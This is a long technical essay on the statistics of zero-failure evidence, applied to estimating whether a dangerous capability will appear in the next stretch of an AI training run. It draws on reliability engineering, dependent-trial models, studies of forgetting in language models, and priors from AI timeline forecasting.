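Averaging over many priors still leaves the estimate dependent on which priors are included. Jiang and Feng (2024), in *Bayesian inference of reliability in the case of zero-failure data*, average the results from a range of Beta priors. For twenty items with no failures, they estimate a reliability of 0.978 to 0.981, or a failure rate of about 2%, and they call the method robust because the estimate barely moves when they change the range. But they change only the limit on the number of successes built into the prior. The number of failures built in always ranges from zero to one and averages about a half, so the result is close to the Jeffreys figure of 2.4%. Letting that number range from zero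 to two would roughly double the estimated failure rate.

### Priors built from other evidence

An informative prior uses what people already know about the failure rate. Harman says this knowledge can come from physical theory, computer analysis, earlier tests of the same product, industry data, experience with similar devices and expert opinion. For military systems, Harman considers data from an earlier test phase of the same system the easiest to defend.

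Reliability engineers turned this into a test procedure in the 1970s. Martz and Waller (1979), in *Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure*, use a Gamma prior to calculate how long a product must run without failing to meet a requirement. The report version, Waller and Martz (1977), in *A Bayesian Zero-Failure (BAZE) Reliability Demonstration Testing Procedure for Components*, was written for parts of nuclear reactor safety systems. It proceeds as follows:

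1. An engineer names a low failure rate and a high one, usually so that there is a 5% chance of the true rate being below the first and a 5% chance of its being above the second.
2. Printed charts convert these two rates into a Gamma(a, b) prior.
3. The engineer chooses the highest acceptable rate, λ₁, and the probability with which the true rate should be below it after a clean test.
4. The required test time is θ/λ₁ − b, where θ is the point below which a Gamma(a, 1) variable falls with that probability.
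5. The product passes only if nothing fails in that time, which the engineer can divide among several units.

In the worked example, the two rates are 0.085 and 4.8 failures per million hours. The charts give a = 1 and b = 600,000 hours, so the engineer's judgement counts for as much as 600,000 hours of testing. To be 70% sure that the rate is below 2 per million hours, the engineer needs 601,987 hours in total, of which only 1,987 must be actual testing. Waller and Martz calculate that the component has a 99.7% chance of passing.

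A test that the engineer is almost certain to pass provides very little evidence, and the length of this one depends mostly on rounding. The charts give b as about 603,440 hours, which the example rounds to 600,000. Without rounding, the required test time is minus 1,450 hours, so the procedure requires no test. Raising the assurance from 70% to 95% increases the required time to about 898,000 hours and lowers the chance of passing to 40%. Waller and Martz recommend checking a plan's sensitivity before using it. When they raised the chance of the true rate lying beyond each limit from 5% to 10%, the assurance from the 1,987-hour plan fell from 70% to 66%.

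*Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) reviews the options for engineers who have seen no failures. A prior based on data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results than a default prior. Empirical Bayes methods fit the prior to the spread of failure rates among similar machines, and hierarchical Bayes methods also allow for uncertainty about that spread. Another option is to break a complex system into parts or processes that have failed before and combine their failure rates. A later section discusses whether other training runs are similar enough to provide a prior.

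If an engineer has only a rough idea of the average, Atwood and Vaurio suggest a constrained noninformative prior. Atwood developed this method in 1994 after a study of emergency cooling systems in nuclear power plants. These systems could fail in several ways, and the study estimated the probability of each for every year from 1987 to 1993. With Jeffreys priors, the estimated failure probability was higher for every single year than for the seven years combined. The priors had pulled each yearly estimate towards one half, most strongly in 1993, when the plants had only two unplanned demands on the systems.

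The constrained prior fixes the mean at a realistic value and otherwise stays as close as possible to the Jeffreys prior. For a hazard rate with mean λ₀, it is Gamma(½, 1/(2λ₀)), which is equivalent to half a failure in an exposure of 1/(2λ₀). If a developer had reason to expect a hazard rate of 0.05 per doubling, the prior would be Gamma(½, 10). After twenty doublings without a failure, the posterior would be Gamma(½, 30), with a mean of 0.017 and a credible bound of 0.064.

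This prior adjusts too little to new data, which matters most when the expected rate is wrong. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, apply it to a pump that engineers expect to fail once in a thousand starts. Even if the pump fails in 25 of 50 starts, the estimate rises only to about 5%, because the prior assigns almost no probability to high failure rates. They compare alternatives that give high rates more probability, including a mixture with a 1% chance that the pump has deteriorated. AI developers would have good reason to want such a prior, since they are testing for the possibility that the next model differs sharply from earlier ones.

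### When caution backfires

Winkler and colleagues object to using deliberately pessimistic figures in decisions, and they recalculate the newborn's case with an informative prior. They chose Beta(1, 999), based on what they knew about the test and on information from medical experts. The 13,000 correct negatives updated this prior to Beta(1, 13,999), which put the chance of a false positive at 1 in 14,000. The baby's chance of having the disorder was then 5.3%, nearly three times the 1.8% calculated from the 95% upper bound.

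They used the posterior mean because the question concerned a single test result, and the mean is the probability of a false positive on that test. Here too, the default priors give different answers, as the same calculation gives 4.9% with a uniform prior and 9.4% with a Jeffreys prior.

A developer choosing between two training recipes could make a similar mistake. Suppose the old recipe is known to produce a dangerous model 10% of the time, and the new one has had twenty clean trials. The old recipe looks safer if its 10% is compared with the new one's upper bound of 13.9%. But the new recipe's expected failure rate is 4.5% under the uniform prior and 2.4% under the Jeffreys prior, so choosing the old recipe would at least double the risk.

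Informative priors can also imply claims that nobody intended. For the new contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues assume an average risk of 0.15%, equal to that of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. The Beta distribution that fits both judgements is Beta(0.042, 27.96). After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk falls to 0.022%, about a seventh of its starting value. That is a large drop, given that the old agent would have a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients.

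Because a is only 0.042, the Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior implies about a two-thirds chance, before any patient has received the agent, that it harms fewer than one person in a million. Atwood's constrained prior with the same mean is roughly Beta(0.498, 331), which gives an expected risk of 0.10% after the same 167 patients. The two priors also have similar 95th percentiles, but the expected risks they give after those patients differ by a factor of more than four. An analyst who asks experts for a prior should therefore also ask how likely they think it is that the risk is practically zero.

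### The case for default priors

Atwood, who devised an alternative to the Jeffreys prior, still calls a noninformative prior ideal "from the viewpoint of defensibility". People with various agendas challenge risk assessments, and a standard prior gives them less to dispute. This matters especially when the organisation choosing the prior benefits from a low estimate. A developer that wants to continue a training run could, in good faith, choose a prior as influential as the one in Waller and Martz's example, and the test results would then barely affect the estimate.

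A default prior also makes records comparable. If every developer uses the same prior, two estimates differ because the records differ, not because one developer was more optimistic. Tuyl and colleagues recommend the uniform prior as the default. One argument for it is that the Jeffreys density is infinite at zero, which strengthens the impression of safety that a clean record already gives. The uniform prior produces higher estimates, which is an advantage in a safety assessment as long as nobody takes them for best guesses.

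Winkler and colleagues are right that no default is neutral, but the informative priors they recommend work best when there is relevant experience to draw on, as there was for contrast agents and blood tests. For a capability that no model has yet shown, an informative prior may be little more than a guess. A developer can then report results under both the uniform and the Jeffreys prior, and add an informative prior if outsiders can check its sources. Harman advises testers to choose the prior and compare alternatives before they collect data, so that they can't pick the one that gives the most convenient answer. If a decision would differ between failure rates of 2.4% and 4.5%, twenty clean trials are too few to base it on.

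## Why are checkpoints from one training run not independent trials?

The bounds in the last two sections came from twenty models trained separately. The running example has only one model, which the developer tests after each of twenty doublings of compute. Each checkpoint comes from training the previous one further, so it would be wrong to count the clean checkpoints as twenty trials and again get a bound of 13.9%.

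As the first section explained, when tests are perfect and the model keeps any capability it acquires, the last clean test implies all the earlier ones. For the training run,

Pr(all twenty checkpoints test clean) = Pr(checkpoint 20 tests clean) = S(20)

An analyst who treated the checkpoints as independent would multiply twenty probabilities. At a hazard rate of 0.05 per doubling, checkpoint k is clean with probability exp(−0.05k), and the product of all twenty is exp(−10.5), or about one in 36,000. The correct probability of a clean record is exp(−1), or 37%, so the analyst would reject a hazard rate that fits the record well. The same mistake gives a 95% upper bound of 0.014 per doubling, when the correct bound is 0.15.

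### The chain-rule reply

A statistician could reply that probabilities can multiply without independence. To get through twenty doublings without onset, a run must get through the first, then the second given that it got through the first, and so on. Rodríguez, in *Discrete Time Models*, part of a set of Princeton course notes, writes survival as a product of this kind. For twenty intervals it is

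S(20) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₂₀)

Here h₁ is the probability of onset in the first interval, h₂ is the probability of onset in the second given none in the first, and so on. If they all equal h, the probability of a clean record is (1 − h)^20, which is the formula for twenty independent trials. Setting it to 0.05 gives the familiar upper bound of 0.139 on h.

This argument does not require checkpoints to be independent. Rodríguez makes the same point about a standard technique in which researchers split each patient's history into intervals and analyse them as if they were separate yes-or-no trials. The technique works even if the intervals are not independent, because the likelihood for the patient histories has the same form as the likelihood for separate trials.

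The reply is correct, and it explains why the bound of 3.00/t on a constant hazard rate is valid for a single run. But the bound is on h, the chance that onset falls within one particular interval, whereas the failure probability p in the earlier sections was the chance that a newly trained model is dangerous. The value of h therefore depends on how long the developer makes the intervals.

### Twenty tests or two hundred

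Suppose the developer saves ten checkpoints per doubling instead of one, and all 200 tests are clean. Setting (1 − h)^200 to 0.05 gives a bound of 0.015 per test, nearly ten times lower than before. But the training run is the same, and all anyone knows about onset is still that T > 20.

The bound fell because each interval is now a tenth as long and has only a share of the area under the original interval's hazard curve. Combining ten of the new intervals gives 1 − (1 − 0.015)^10, which is 0.139 again if 0.015 is left unrounded. For a further twenty doublings, which would double the exposure, the bound is 95% with either testing schedule.

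The table compares these two records with 200 models, each trained separately for twenty doublings and tested once at the end. It assumes a constant hazard rate per doubling throughout.

| Clean record | Bound per test | Bound for one more doubling | Bound for twenty more doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, 20 tests | 13.9% | 13.9% | 95% |
| One run, 200 tests | 1.5% | 13.9% | 95% |
| 200 runs, one test each | 1.5% | 0.07% | 1.5% |

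Both records with 200 tests have the same bound per test, but the separate runs contain 200 times as much exposure, which engineers call total time on test. A developer with a single run could make its bound per test as low as it liked by saving and testing checkpoints more often. If it tested after each of a million training steps, the bound would be three in a million per step, but the bound for another twenty doublings would still be 95%.

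One independent trial with no failures gives the same 95% bound. Over a stretch of training as long as the whole run, the record counts as a single trial, no matter how many tests it includes.

### An onset point that is fixed but unknown

The chain-rule argument gives a useful bound only if it is reasonable to model onset with a constant hazard rate. Alternatively, the architecture, the data and the starting values may already determine where this run will cross the threshold. Onset might then come at 20.3 doublings or at 27, and the developer doesn't know which.

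On this view, a clean record through 20 doublings rules out every onset point up to 20 and is equally certain under every later one. The record is therefore no evidence for 27 over 20.3, even though an onset point of 20.3 means the capability will appear in the next doubling and 27 means it will not. The record alone thus gives no bound below 100% on the probability of onset in the next doubling, and the same would be true of the 2,001st doubling after 2,000 clean ones. Estimating that probability requires a prior on the onset point, which the next section discusses.

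Some evidence suggests that onset is random, at least between runs. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines small models from Pythia, a public family of language models with many saved checkpoints. It compares ten runs with different random starting values at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some capabilities appear abruptly and at unpredictable points in training, when the model learns which earlier words to attend to for the task.

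This supports treating a run's onset point as a draw from a population of possible runs. However, the developer makes that draw when choosing the starting values, before the first checkpoint exists. A hazard rate can still describe the developer's uncertainty about the onset point. But a constant hazard rate is then a claim about how onset points are spread across runs, and no number of clean checkpoints from one run can test that claim.

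### How much dependence costs

Statisticians have models for trials that fall between fully independent and fully redundant. *Statistical inference in Bernoulli trials with dependence* (Klotz, 1973) introduced one in which each result depends on the one before it. *Confidence Limits for Digital Error Rates from Dependent Transmissions*, a US government report by Crow and Miles, used Klotz's results to calculate how reliable a communication system is when an error in one transmission affects the chance of an error in the next.

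The Klotz model has two parameters. One is p, the chance that any given trial fails. The other is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure, here called r. The model also requires p to stay the same from trial to trial, so failures must begin as often as they end. They end with probability p(1 − r) per trial, so the chance of a failure straight after a success must be

(1 − r)p / (1 − p)

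A record of n clean trials consists of one success followed by n − 1 further successes, each coming straight after a success. Its probability is

(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − r)p/(1 − p)]^(n−1)

If r equals p, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n. If r is 1, the bracket equals one and the formula reduces to 1 − p, whatever the number of trials. Setting the probability of twenty clean trials to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on p. The last column of the table gives the effective number of trials, which is how many independent trials would produce the same bound.

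| Chance r that a failure follows a failure | 95% upper bound on p | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to p (independence) | 0.139 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |

For checkpoints, r = 0.9 means that a model with the dangerous capability has a 10% chance of losing it by the next test. Even then, twenty clean tests provide only as much evidence as four independent ones. Testing more often does not help much, because checkpoints closer together resemble each other more. If the model has a 10% chance of losing the capability over a doubling, it has about a 1% chance of losing it over a tenth of a doubling. Testing ten times as often therefore gives 200 clean tests with r = 0.99, and the bound is still 0.53.

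### When more clean tests reduce confidence

In practice an assessor doesn't know r. Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao, who research software reliability, asked what to conclude when an assessor thinks the tests are probably independent but isn't sure. They first answered this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022).

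An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior distribution, which few assessors can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a 75% probability that the failure rate is below some figure. Many priors agree with these beliefs. The method finds the one under which the test results give the least confidence that the system meets its target, and reports that confidence. Anyone who shares the stated beliefs should then be at least that confident, whatever else they think.

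In the first paper, the target is a failure probability of at most 10^-4 each time the system has to act, a figure from the assessment of a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Salako and Zhao consider three assessors whose priors for the failure probability differ but all have a mean of 10^-4.

| Prior | Initial confidence that the target is met |
|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 60% |
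| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% |

Each assessor also allows a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated, so that failures cluster, and a 5% chance that they are negatively correlated, so that failures and successes tend to alternate. That leaves a 90% chance that the tests are independent. As clean tests accumulate, the conservative confidence at first stays close to the figure that assumes independence. Later, the figure that assumes independence rises towards certainty, while the conservative one peaks and then falls towards zero. The two figures stay close for longest for the assessor who began at 83%.

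The reason is easier to see in an example with simpler beliefs, from *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), which extends the method to assessors who can't specify a whole prior for the failure probability. The assessor is 75% sure that the failure probability is at most 10^-5 and wants to know whether it is at most 10^-4. The figures below come from the paper's formula, with a 5% chance of positive correlation.

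| Clean tests | Lowest confidence, tests certainly independent | Lowest confidence, 5% chance of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The worst-case prior puts the whole 5% on the possibility that the failure probability is just above 10^-4 and the tests are perfectly correlated. Such a system passes every test with probability 0.9999, no matter how many tests there are. A good system with independent tests and a failure probability of 10^-5 will eventually fail one, and has only a 5% chance of passing 300,000 in a row. A very long clean record therefore favors the bad system over the good one.

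The fall to zero depends on how pessimistic this prior is. If the assessor thought good and bad systems equally likely to have perfectly correlated tests, confidence would still rise and then fall, but only back to about 75%, where it started. Small doubts about independence can still change the results greatly. After 100,000 clean tests of a system that could not be fault-free, Salako and Zhao obtain a 99% bound of 4.7 × 10^-5 under independence. Allowing a chance of about a third of one percent that the tests are positively correlated raises the bound to 0.1, roughly 2,000 times higher. Doubts about negative correlation make almost no difference when no test has failed, because a system that tends to alternate between success and failure is unlikely to pass every test.

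An important exception is a system simple enough that it may contain no faults. A fault-free system passes every test, so it explains a long clean record as well as perfect correlation does. If the assessor gives a 70% chance to a fault-free system and a 5% chance to positive correlation, the conservative confidence rises with more clean tests but levels off at about 93%, because those tests cannot distinguish the two explanations.

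If the chance of positive correlation is 30% or more, however, the conservative confidence stays at about 70% no matter how many tests come back clean. A developer with one training run is closer to this case, because positive correlation between its checkpoints is close to certain. Suppose the developer is 70% sure that the run can never reach the capability threshold, perhaps because the model is too small. Under this kind of statistical model, clean checkpoints need not make the developer any surer.

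Salako and Zhao also show that a few early failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than a perfect record would. A record with both failures and successes cannot come from perfectly correlated tests, so later successes are stronger evidence. They are considering self-driving cars, whose software nobody expects to be perfect. A developer watching for onset can't benefit this way, because under perfect retention the first failure is the event it feared, and every later test would also fail.

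Both papers acknowledge the limitation that the Klotz model is stationary, meaning that the chance of failure is the same at every test. Salako and Zhao note that it therefore cannot represent software updates that remove or add faults. Every training step is an update, and developers expect capabilities to grow. When r is 1, the Klotz model implies that a clean run will stay clean for ever, which nobody would assume about a model still in training. For failure probabilities that change over time, Salako and Zhao recommend estimating the chance of getting through a future period without failure. For a training run, that is the ratio S(u + s)/S(u) from the first section. The effective numbers of trials above show how quickly dependence reduces the evidence, but they are not bounds for an actual run.

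### Do models keep the capabilities they acquire?

The argument that the last clean test makes the earlier ones redundant depends on capability never falling during training. Developers often treat the absence of such declines as a sign of healthy training. *MaP* (2025), which proposes a way to make evaluation during training more reliable, starts from the intuition that a later checkpoint should perform at least as well as an earlier one. It measures how far this holds with Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares every pair of checkpoints and counts how often the later one scores higher.

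Much of the movement in real scores between checkpoints is noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked at the last 30 checkpoints of models with a billion parameters and found that accuracy on a set of school science questions varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. Small tests are much noisier. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a team that chose between checkpoints using 36 questions. With that few questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points. When the team retested with 500 questions, the best scores fell by 7 to 11 points, and the differences between neighbouring checkpoints were smaller than the noise.

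*ZGCM-1* (2026) reports tests of 54 checkpoints from one pretraining run (the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text). On three benchmarks, the changes from one checkpoint to the next reflected sampling noise as much as capability, so the developers relied on scores averaged over five neighbouring checkpoints. If a model's score crosses a threshold and then drops back, the cause may be noise rather than a change in the model.

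Published training curves can also look smoother than they should, because developers choose benchmarks partly for their smoothness. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi model, kept the benchmarks on which scores rose steadily with training and dropped the noisy ones. *Olmo 3* (2025) removed several benchmarks with only two possible answers, on which models tended to switch back and forth between the more and less common answer. These choices are sensible for tracking progress, but the remaining curves are weak evidence that capabilities in general never decline.

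Some declines are too large and systematic to be noise. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight Pythia models at eight checkpoints, most with twice the training data of the one before. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, got worse at eight of twelve tasks during pretraining. One of these tasks tests whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions, and another requires it to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word. On one task, the largest model was among the best until its performance dropped late in training. Michaelov and Bergen add that *Inverse Scaling* (2023) found broadly similar patterns during the training of Anthropic's models, with some further declines only in the largest ones.

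The eight-out-of-twelve figure is weak evidence of how common such declines are, because Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do worse. Many of the tasks also penalise following a familiar pattern too closely. A model that repeats more misconceptions as it reads more text has arguably become better at imitating its data, and it may still have the knowledge needed to answer correctly. It is harder to see why further pretraining would make a model worse at designing a weapon or doing a researcher's job.

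Reversals seem more common late in training, when developers fine-tune a model for particular tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned three small models, using reinforcement learning in some runs and worked examples in others, and saved eight checkpoints from each run. The models answered between 6.4% and 56.1% of the questions in a benchmark correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end. Individual answers often switched between right and wrong several times.

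The highest figures, from 39% to 56%, come from a multiple-choice science test with four options per question. A model that guessed at random would get 90% of the questions right at least once in eight attempts but only 25% right on the last attempt, a gap of 65 points. Guessing could therefore explain much of what looks like forgetting on that test. It explains less on the two mathematics benchmarks, where the figures run from 6.4% to 29.8%.

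Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, measure forgetting across nearly 30 combinations of model and training method. They correct for lucky guesses, because two models that answer yes-or-no questions at random will appear to show forgetting on a quarter of them. They find mostly low to moderate forgetting, and larger models tend to forget less. They also warn that a model may appear to have lost knowledge only because the test no longer draws it out. For instance, one kind of model trained further on code would answer a question about US presidents and then continue with a block of code, which made its answer hard to extract.

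That distinction matters for dangerous capabilities because an attacker with access to the model can try other prompts or retrain it. If a capability counts as present whenever a determined user could bring it out, it is likely to be more persistent than one would infer from test scores. Developers also try to prevent real losses of capability. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that mixing pretraining data back in during fine-tuning greatly reduces forgetting, even at high learning rates, which change the model more at each training step.

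These studies suggest that a model usually keeps a broad capability once it has it, although it can answer a particular question correctly at one checkpoint and incorrectly at a later one. Capability thresholds normally concern broad capabilities, so assuming perfect retention is a reasonable approximation for a threshold such as doing a researcher's whole job. It is a worse approximation for a narrow skill that the model has only just acquired.

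### Why forgetting does not make checkpoints independent

If a model can lose a capability, a clean checkpoint 20 no longer proves that checkpoint 12 was safe. The earlier tests then add information, which matters if the developer has kept copies of old checkpoints or someone has stolen one. Frequent testing also becomes more useful. Half of the run's operations fall between tests 19 and 20, and a capability could appear and disappear undetected in that gap. Ten tests per doubling would be more likely to catch it.

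Independence would require far more forgetting than any of these studies found. In the Klotz model, checkpoints are independent only if r equals p. If one checkpoint in twenty were dangerous, training would have to erase the capability by the next checkpoint 95% of the time. A model that loses it 10% of the time has an r of 0.9, for which the effective number of trials is four. Better methods of preventing forgetting push r closer to 1 and the effective number of trials closer to one.

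Checkpoints also share causes that forgetting does not remove. They have the same architecture, the same initial weights and mostly the same source of training data. If the developer has filtered out the texts a model would need to learn about dangerous pathogens, all twenty checkpoints may test clean for that reason alone, even if the model forgets much between tests. The Klotz model links each result only to the one before it, so it omits this dependence, which is as strong between checkpoints 1 and 20 as between neighbours.

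Random variation in scores doesn't make checkpoints independent trials either. When an unchanged model scores 48% on one test and 52% on the next, the developer has measured one model twice. More measurements help establish how capable that model is, unless the tests all miss the same thing, but they don't show what another training run would have produced.

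## What does one clean run imply about the next stretch of training?

The 13.9% figure is only an upper bound on the probability of onset in the next doubling. A developer deciding whether to pay for another doubling also needs an estimate of the probability itself to weigh against the benefits. That estimate depends on a prior on the hazard rate, a scale for measuring training progress, and an assumption about how the hazard changes during training. The choice between the usual default priors matters less than the other two.

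### From a clean record to a forecast

Suppose first that the hazard rate is a constant λ per doubling. If the developer knew λ, the chance of getting through a further exposure s without onset would be exp(−λs), no matter how long the run had already been clean. Since nobody knows λ, the developer has to average this chance over the posterior distribution. With a flat prior, the posterior density after a clean exposure t is t exp(−λt), and the average is

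Pr(T > t + s | T > t) = ∫ exp(−λs) × t exp(−λt) dλ = t/(t + s)

The chance of onset in the further exposure is therefore s/(t + s). With the Jeffreys prior for recurring events, the posterior is Gamma(½, t), and the chance of onset is

1 − √(t/(t + s))

| Further doublings after 20 clean ones | Chance of onset, flat prior | Chance of onset, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 4.7% |
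| 5 | 20% | 11% |
| 10 | 33% | 18% |
| 20 | 50% | 29% |
| 60 | 75% | 50% |

For a short forecast, putting the posterior mean of 0.05 into the formula for a known hazard rate works almost as well, giving 4.9% for one doubling. For twenty doublings, this shortcut gives 63% instead of 50%. The estimate is too high because it ignores the possibility that λ is very low, which would make the run more likely to survive another twenty doublings.

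By the same formulas, a developer who would accept a 1% chance of onset could add only 15% more compute under the flat prior, or 32% under the Jeffreys prior. Under the flat prior, the chance of onset during the next full doubling would fall to 1% only after 99 clean doublings, at about 6 × 10^49 operations.

### The same result for safety-critical software

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same formula in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), where they asked whether testing could ever show that a program in an aircraft or a nuclear plant is reliable enough. The question arose from requirements for failure rates below 10^-9 per hour, as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Such a requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one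 failure in 30 years.

If a program has run for t hours without failing and the analyst knows nothing else about it, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. Testers would therefore have to watch a program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before they could give it even odds of running for another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini conceded that a flat prior is unrealistic, so they also worked out what an observer would have to believe in advance. In their example, the program must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and it has passed a thousand-hour test. An observer with a Gamma(0.11, 837) prior would conclude that the program meets the requirement, but before the test would already have given it a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. With a Gamma(½, 332,333) prior, that chance is 49.9%. They concluded that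 anyone who believes in such a system after a short test must have believed in it beforehand.

A clean run raises the chance of reaching a later point more for an observer who thought a clean run was less likely. Whatever the prior, the new chance is the probability the observer gave, before the test, to reaching that later point, divided by the probability they gave to getting this far. The observer with the Gamma(0.11, 837) prior gave the program a 92% chance of passing the thousand-hour test, so a pass could make little difference. An observer with a Gamma(0.1003, 1) prior would have given it a 50% chance, so for that observer a pass doubles the chance of lasting a million hours, from 25% to 50%.

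The same limit applies to training runs. If a developer was 80% sure beforehand that the run would stay clean for twenty doublings, then twenty clean doublings multiply the chance of staying clean for all forty by 1/0.8, or 1.25.

Littlewood and Strigini were right on the main point, which is that a long period without failure does not by itself show that a system is extremely reliable, and better statistics cannot make up for the shortage of evidence. They considered other sources of evidence, such as the track record of a development method and mathematical proofs about the program, but expected a combination of them to support only slightly stronger claims. One solution they discussed was to design the surrounding system to rely less on the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, did not let designers assume a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical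 software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, a later international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A constant hazard rate is easier to defend for a finished program than for a model in training, because each training step changes the model. Littlewood and Strigini warned that programmers who change a program to remove a fault may add a worse one, and that there is no limit to how much the failure rate could rise. Only a long period of failure-free running after the change can restore confidence.

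### Operations or doublings

The 4.8% figure for the next doubling depends on counting exposure in doublings. If the developer counts operations instead, the run has an exposure of 1.05 × 10^26 and the next doubling adds the same amount, so s equals t and the flat prior gives a 50% chance of onset. Steps, tokens and days of training on the same hardware give roughly the same answer, because they rise in proportion to operations when a developer trains one model of fixed size.

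| Clock | Exposure so far | Chance of onset in the next doubling, flat prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 1.05 × 10^26 | 50% | 29% |
| Doublings since 10^25 operations | 3.4 | 23% | 12% |
| Doublings since 10^23 operations | 10.0 | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| Doublings since 10^20 operations | 20 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Doublings since the first operation | 86.4 | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Every row describes the same run and its twenty clean tests, but the choice of clock can change the answer by a factor of more than forty. Switching from the flat to the Jeffreys prior changes it by a factor of about two at most.

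The clocks give different results because they rest on different assumptions about the hazard. If the hazard rate is constant per operation, each doubling carries twice the hazard of the one before, and half of the total hazard so far fell between the last two tests. If it is constant per doubling, a single operation at 10^21 was 100,000 times as likely to bring onset as one at 10^26.

For a related problem, a suitable prior does remove this dependence. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial, applies Laplace's rule of succession and gets a 1/3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10/21, or 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using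 this limit, which is again s/(t + s).

Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives the same answer in months as in years, because changing the unit multiplies s and t by the same number. But switching from operations to doublings changes the ratio of s to t, because it stretches the early part of the run and compresses the late part. Sevilla and Erdil also warn that the formula gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

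### Where to start counting

The table of clocks also shows that a developer can lower the estimated risk by starting the count earlier. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, gives the fullest treatment of this problem for an event that has not yet occurred. The event is the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. The report estimates how likely AGI is using only the amount of effort that has gone into the field and the fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2020. It deliberately ignores everything known about what AI systems can do. Its estimates are useful here because they show how the result changes with the assumptions, not as current forecasts.

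The simplest approach is to count each year since 1956, when AI research began as a field, as a failed trial. After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and 20% for the period up to 2036. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. Davidson therefore replaces it with a more general rule with four inputs:

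- the start point, before which failures tell us very little about the chance of success afterwards;
- the definition of a trial;
- the first-trial probability, 1/N, which expresses how hard the task looked at the outset;
- the number of "virtual successes", v, which determines how quickly failures lower the estimate (1 in Laplace's rule and ½ under the Jeffreys prior).

After n failed trials, the chance that the next one succeeds is

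1/(N + n/v)

Davidson chose 1/300 per year as his central value for the first-trial probability, based on the record of ambitious research programmes, major inventions and mathematical conjectures. With one virtual success, this choice lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to about 4%.

The start point has a large effect only when the first-trial probability is high or the start is very early.

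| Start of the count | Chance of AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/100 | First-trial probability 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 12% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 8.9% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Davidson corrects for the implausible start date of 5000 BC, which someone could defend on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work, by giving ancient years less weight than modern ones. Ancient years brought far less technological progress. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress leaves between 139 and 220 trials before 1956, instead of nearly 7,000, and raises the first figure in the bottom row from 0.22% to between 4% and 5%.

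The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson counted 1% increases in total research effort instead of years, the central estimate rose from 4% to 8%. Counting 1% increases in the compute used for the largest AI system raised it to 15%, partly because compute was growing fast enough for many such increases to occur by 2036. Counting percentage increases in compute is equivalent to counting doublings. Davidson chose this measure on the view that each doubling brings a similar amount of progress and that the compute needed for AGI is uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

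Applied to the running example, with each doubling as a trial and one virtual success, Davidson's rule gives these results:

| Chance of onset in the first doubling | Chance in the next doubling after 20 clean ones |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 4.5% |
| 1/10 | 3.3% |
| 1/100 | 0.83% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.098% |

In the last row, twenty clean tests lower the estimate by only 2%, so almost all the reassurance comes from what the developer believed before the run.

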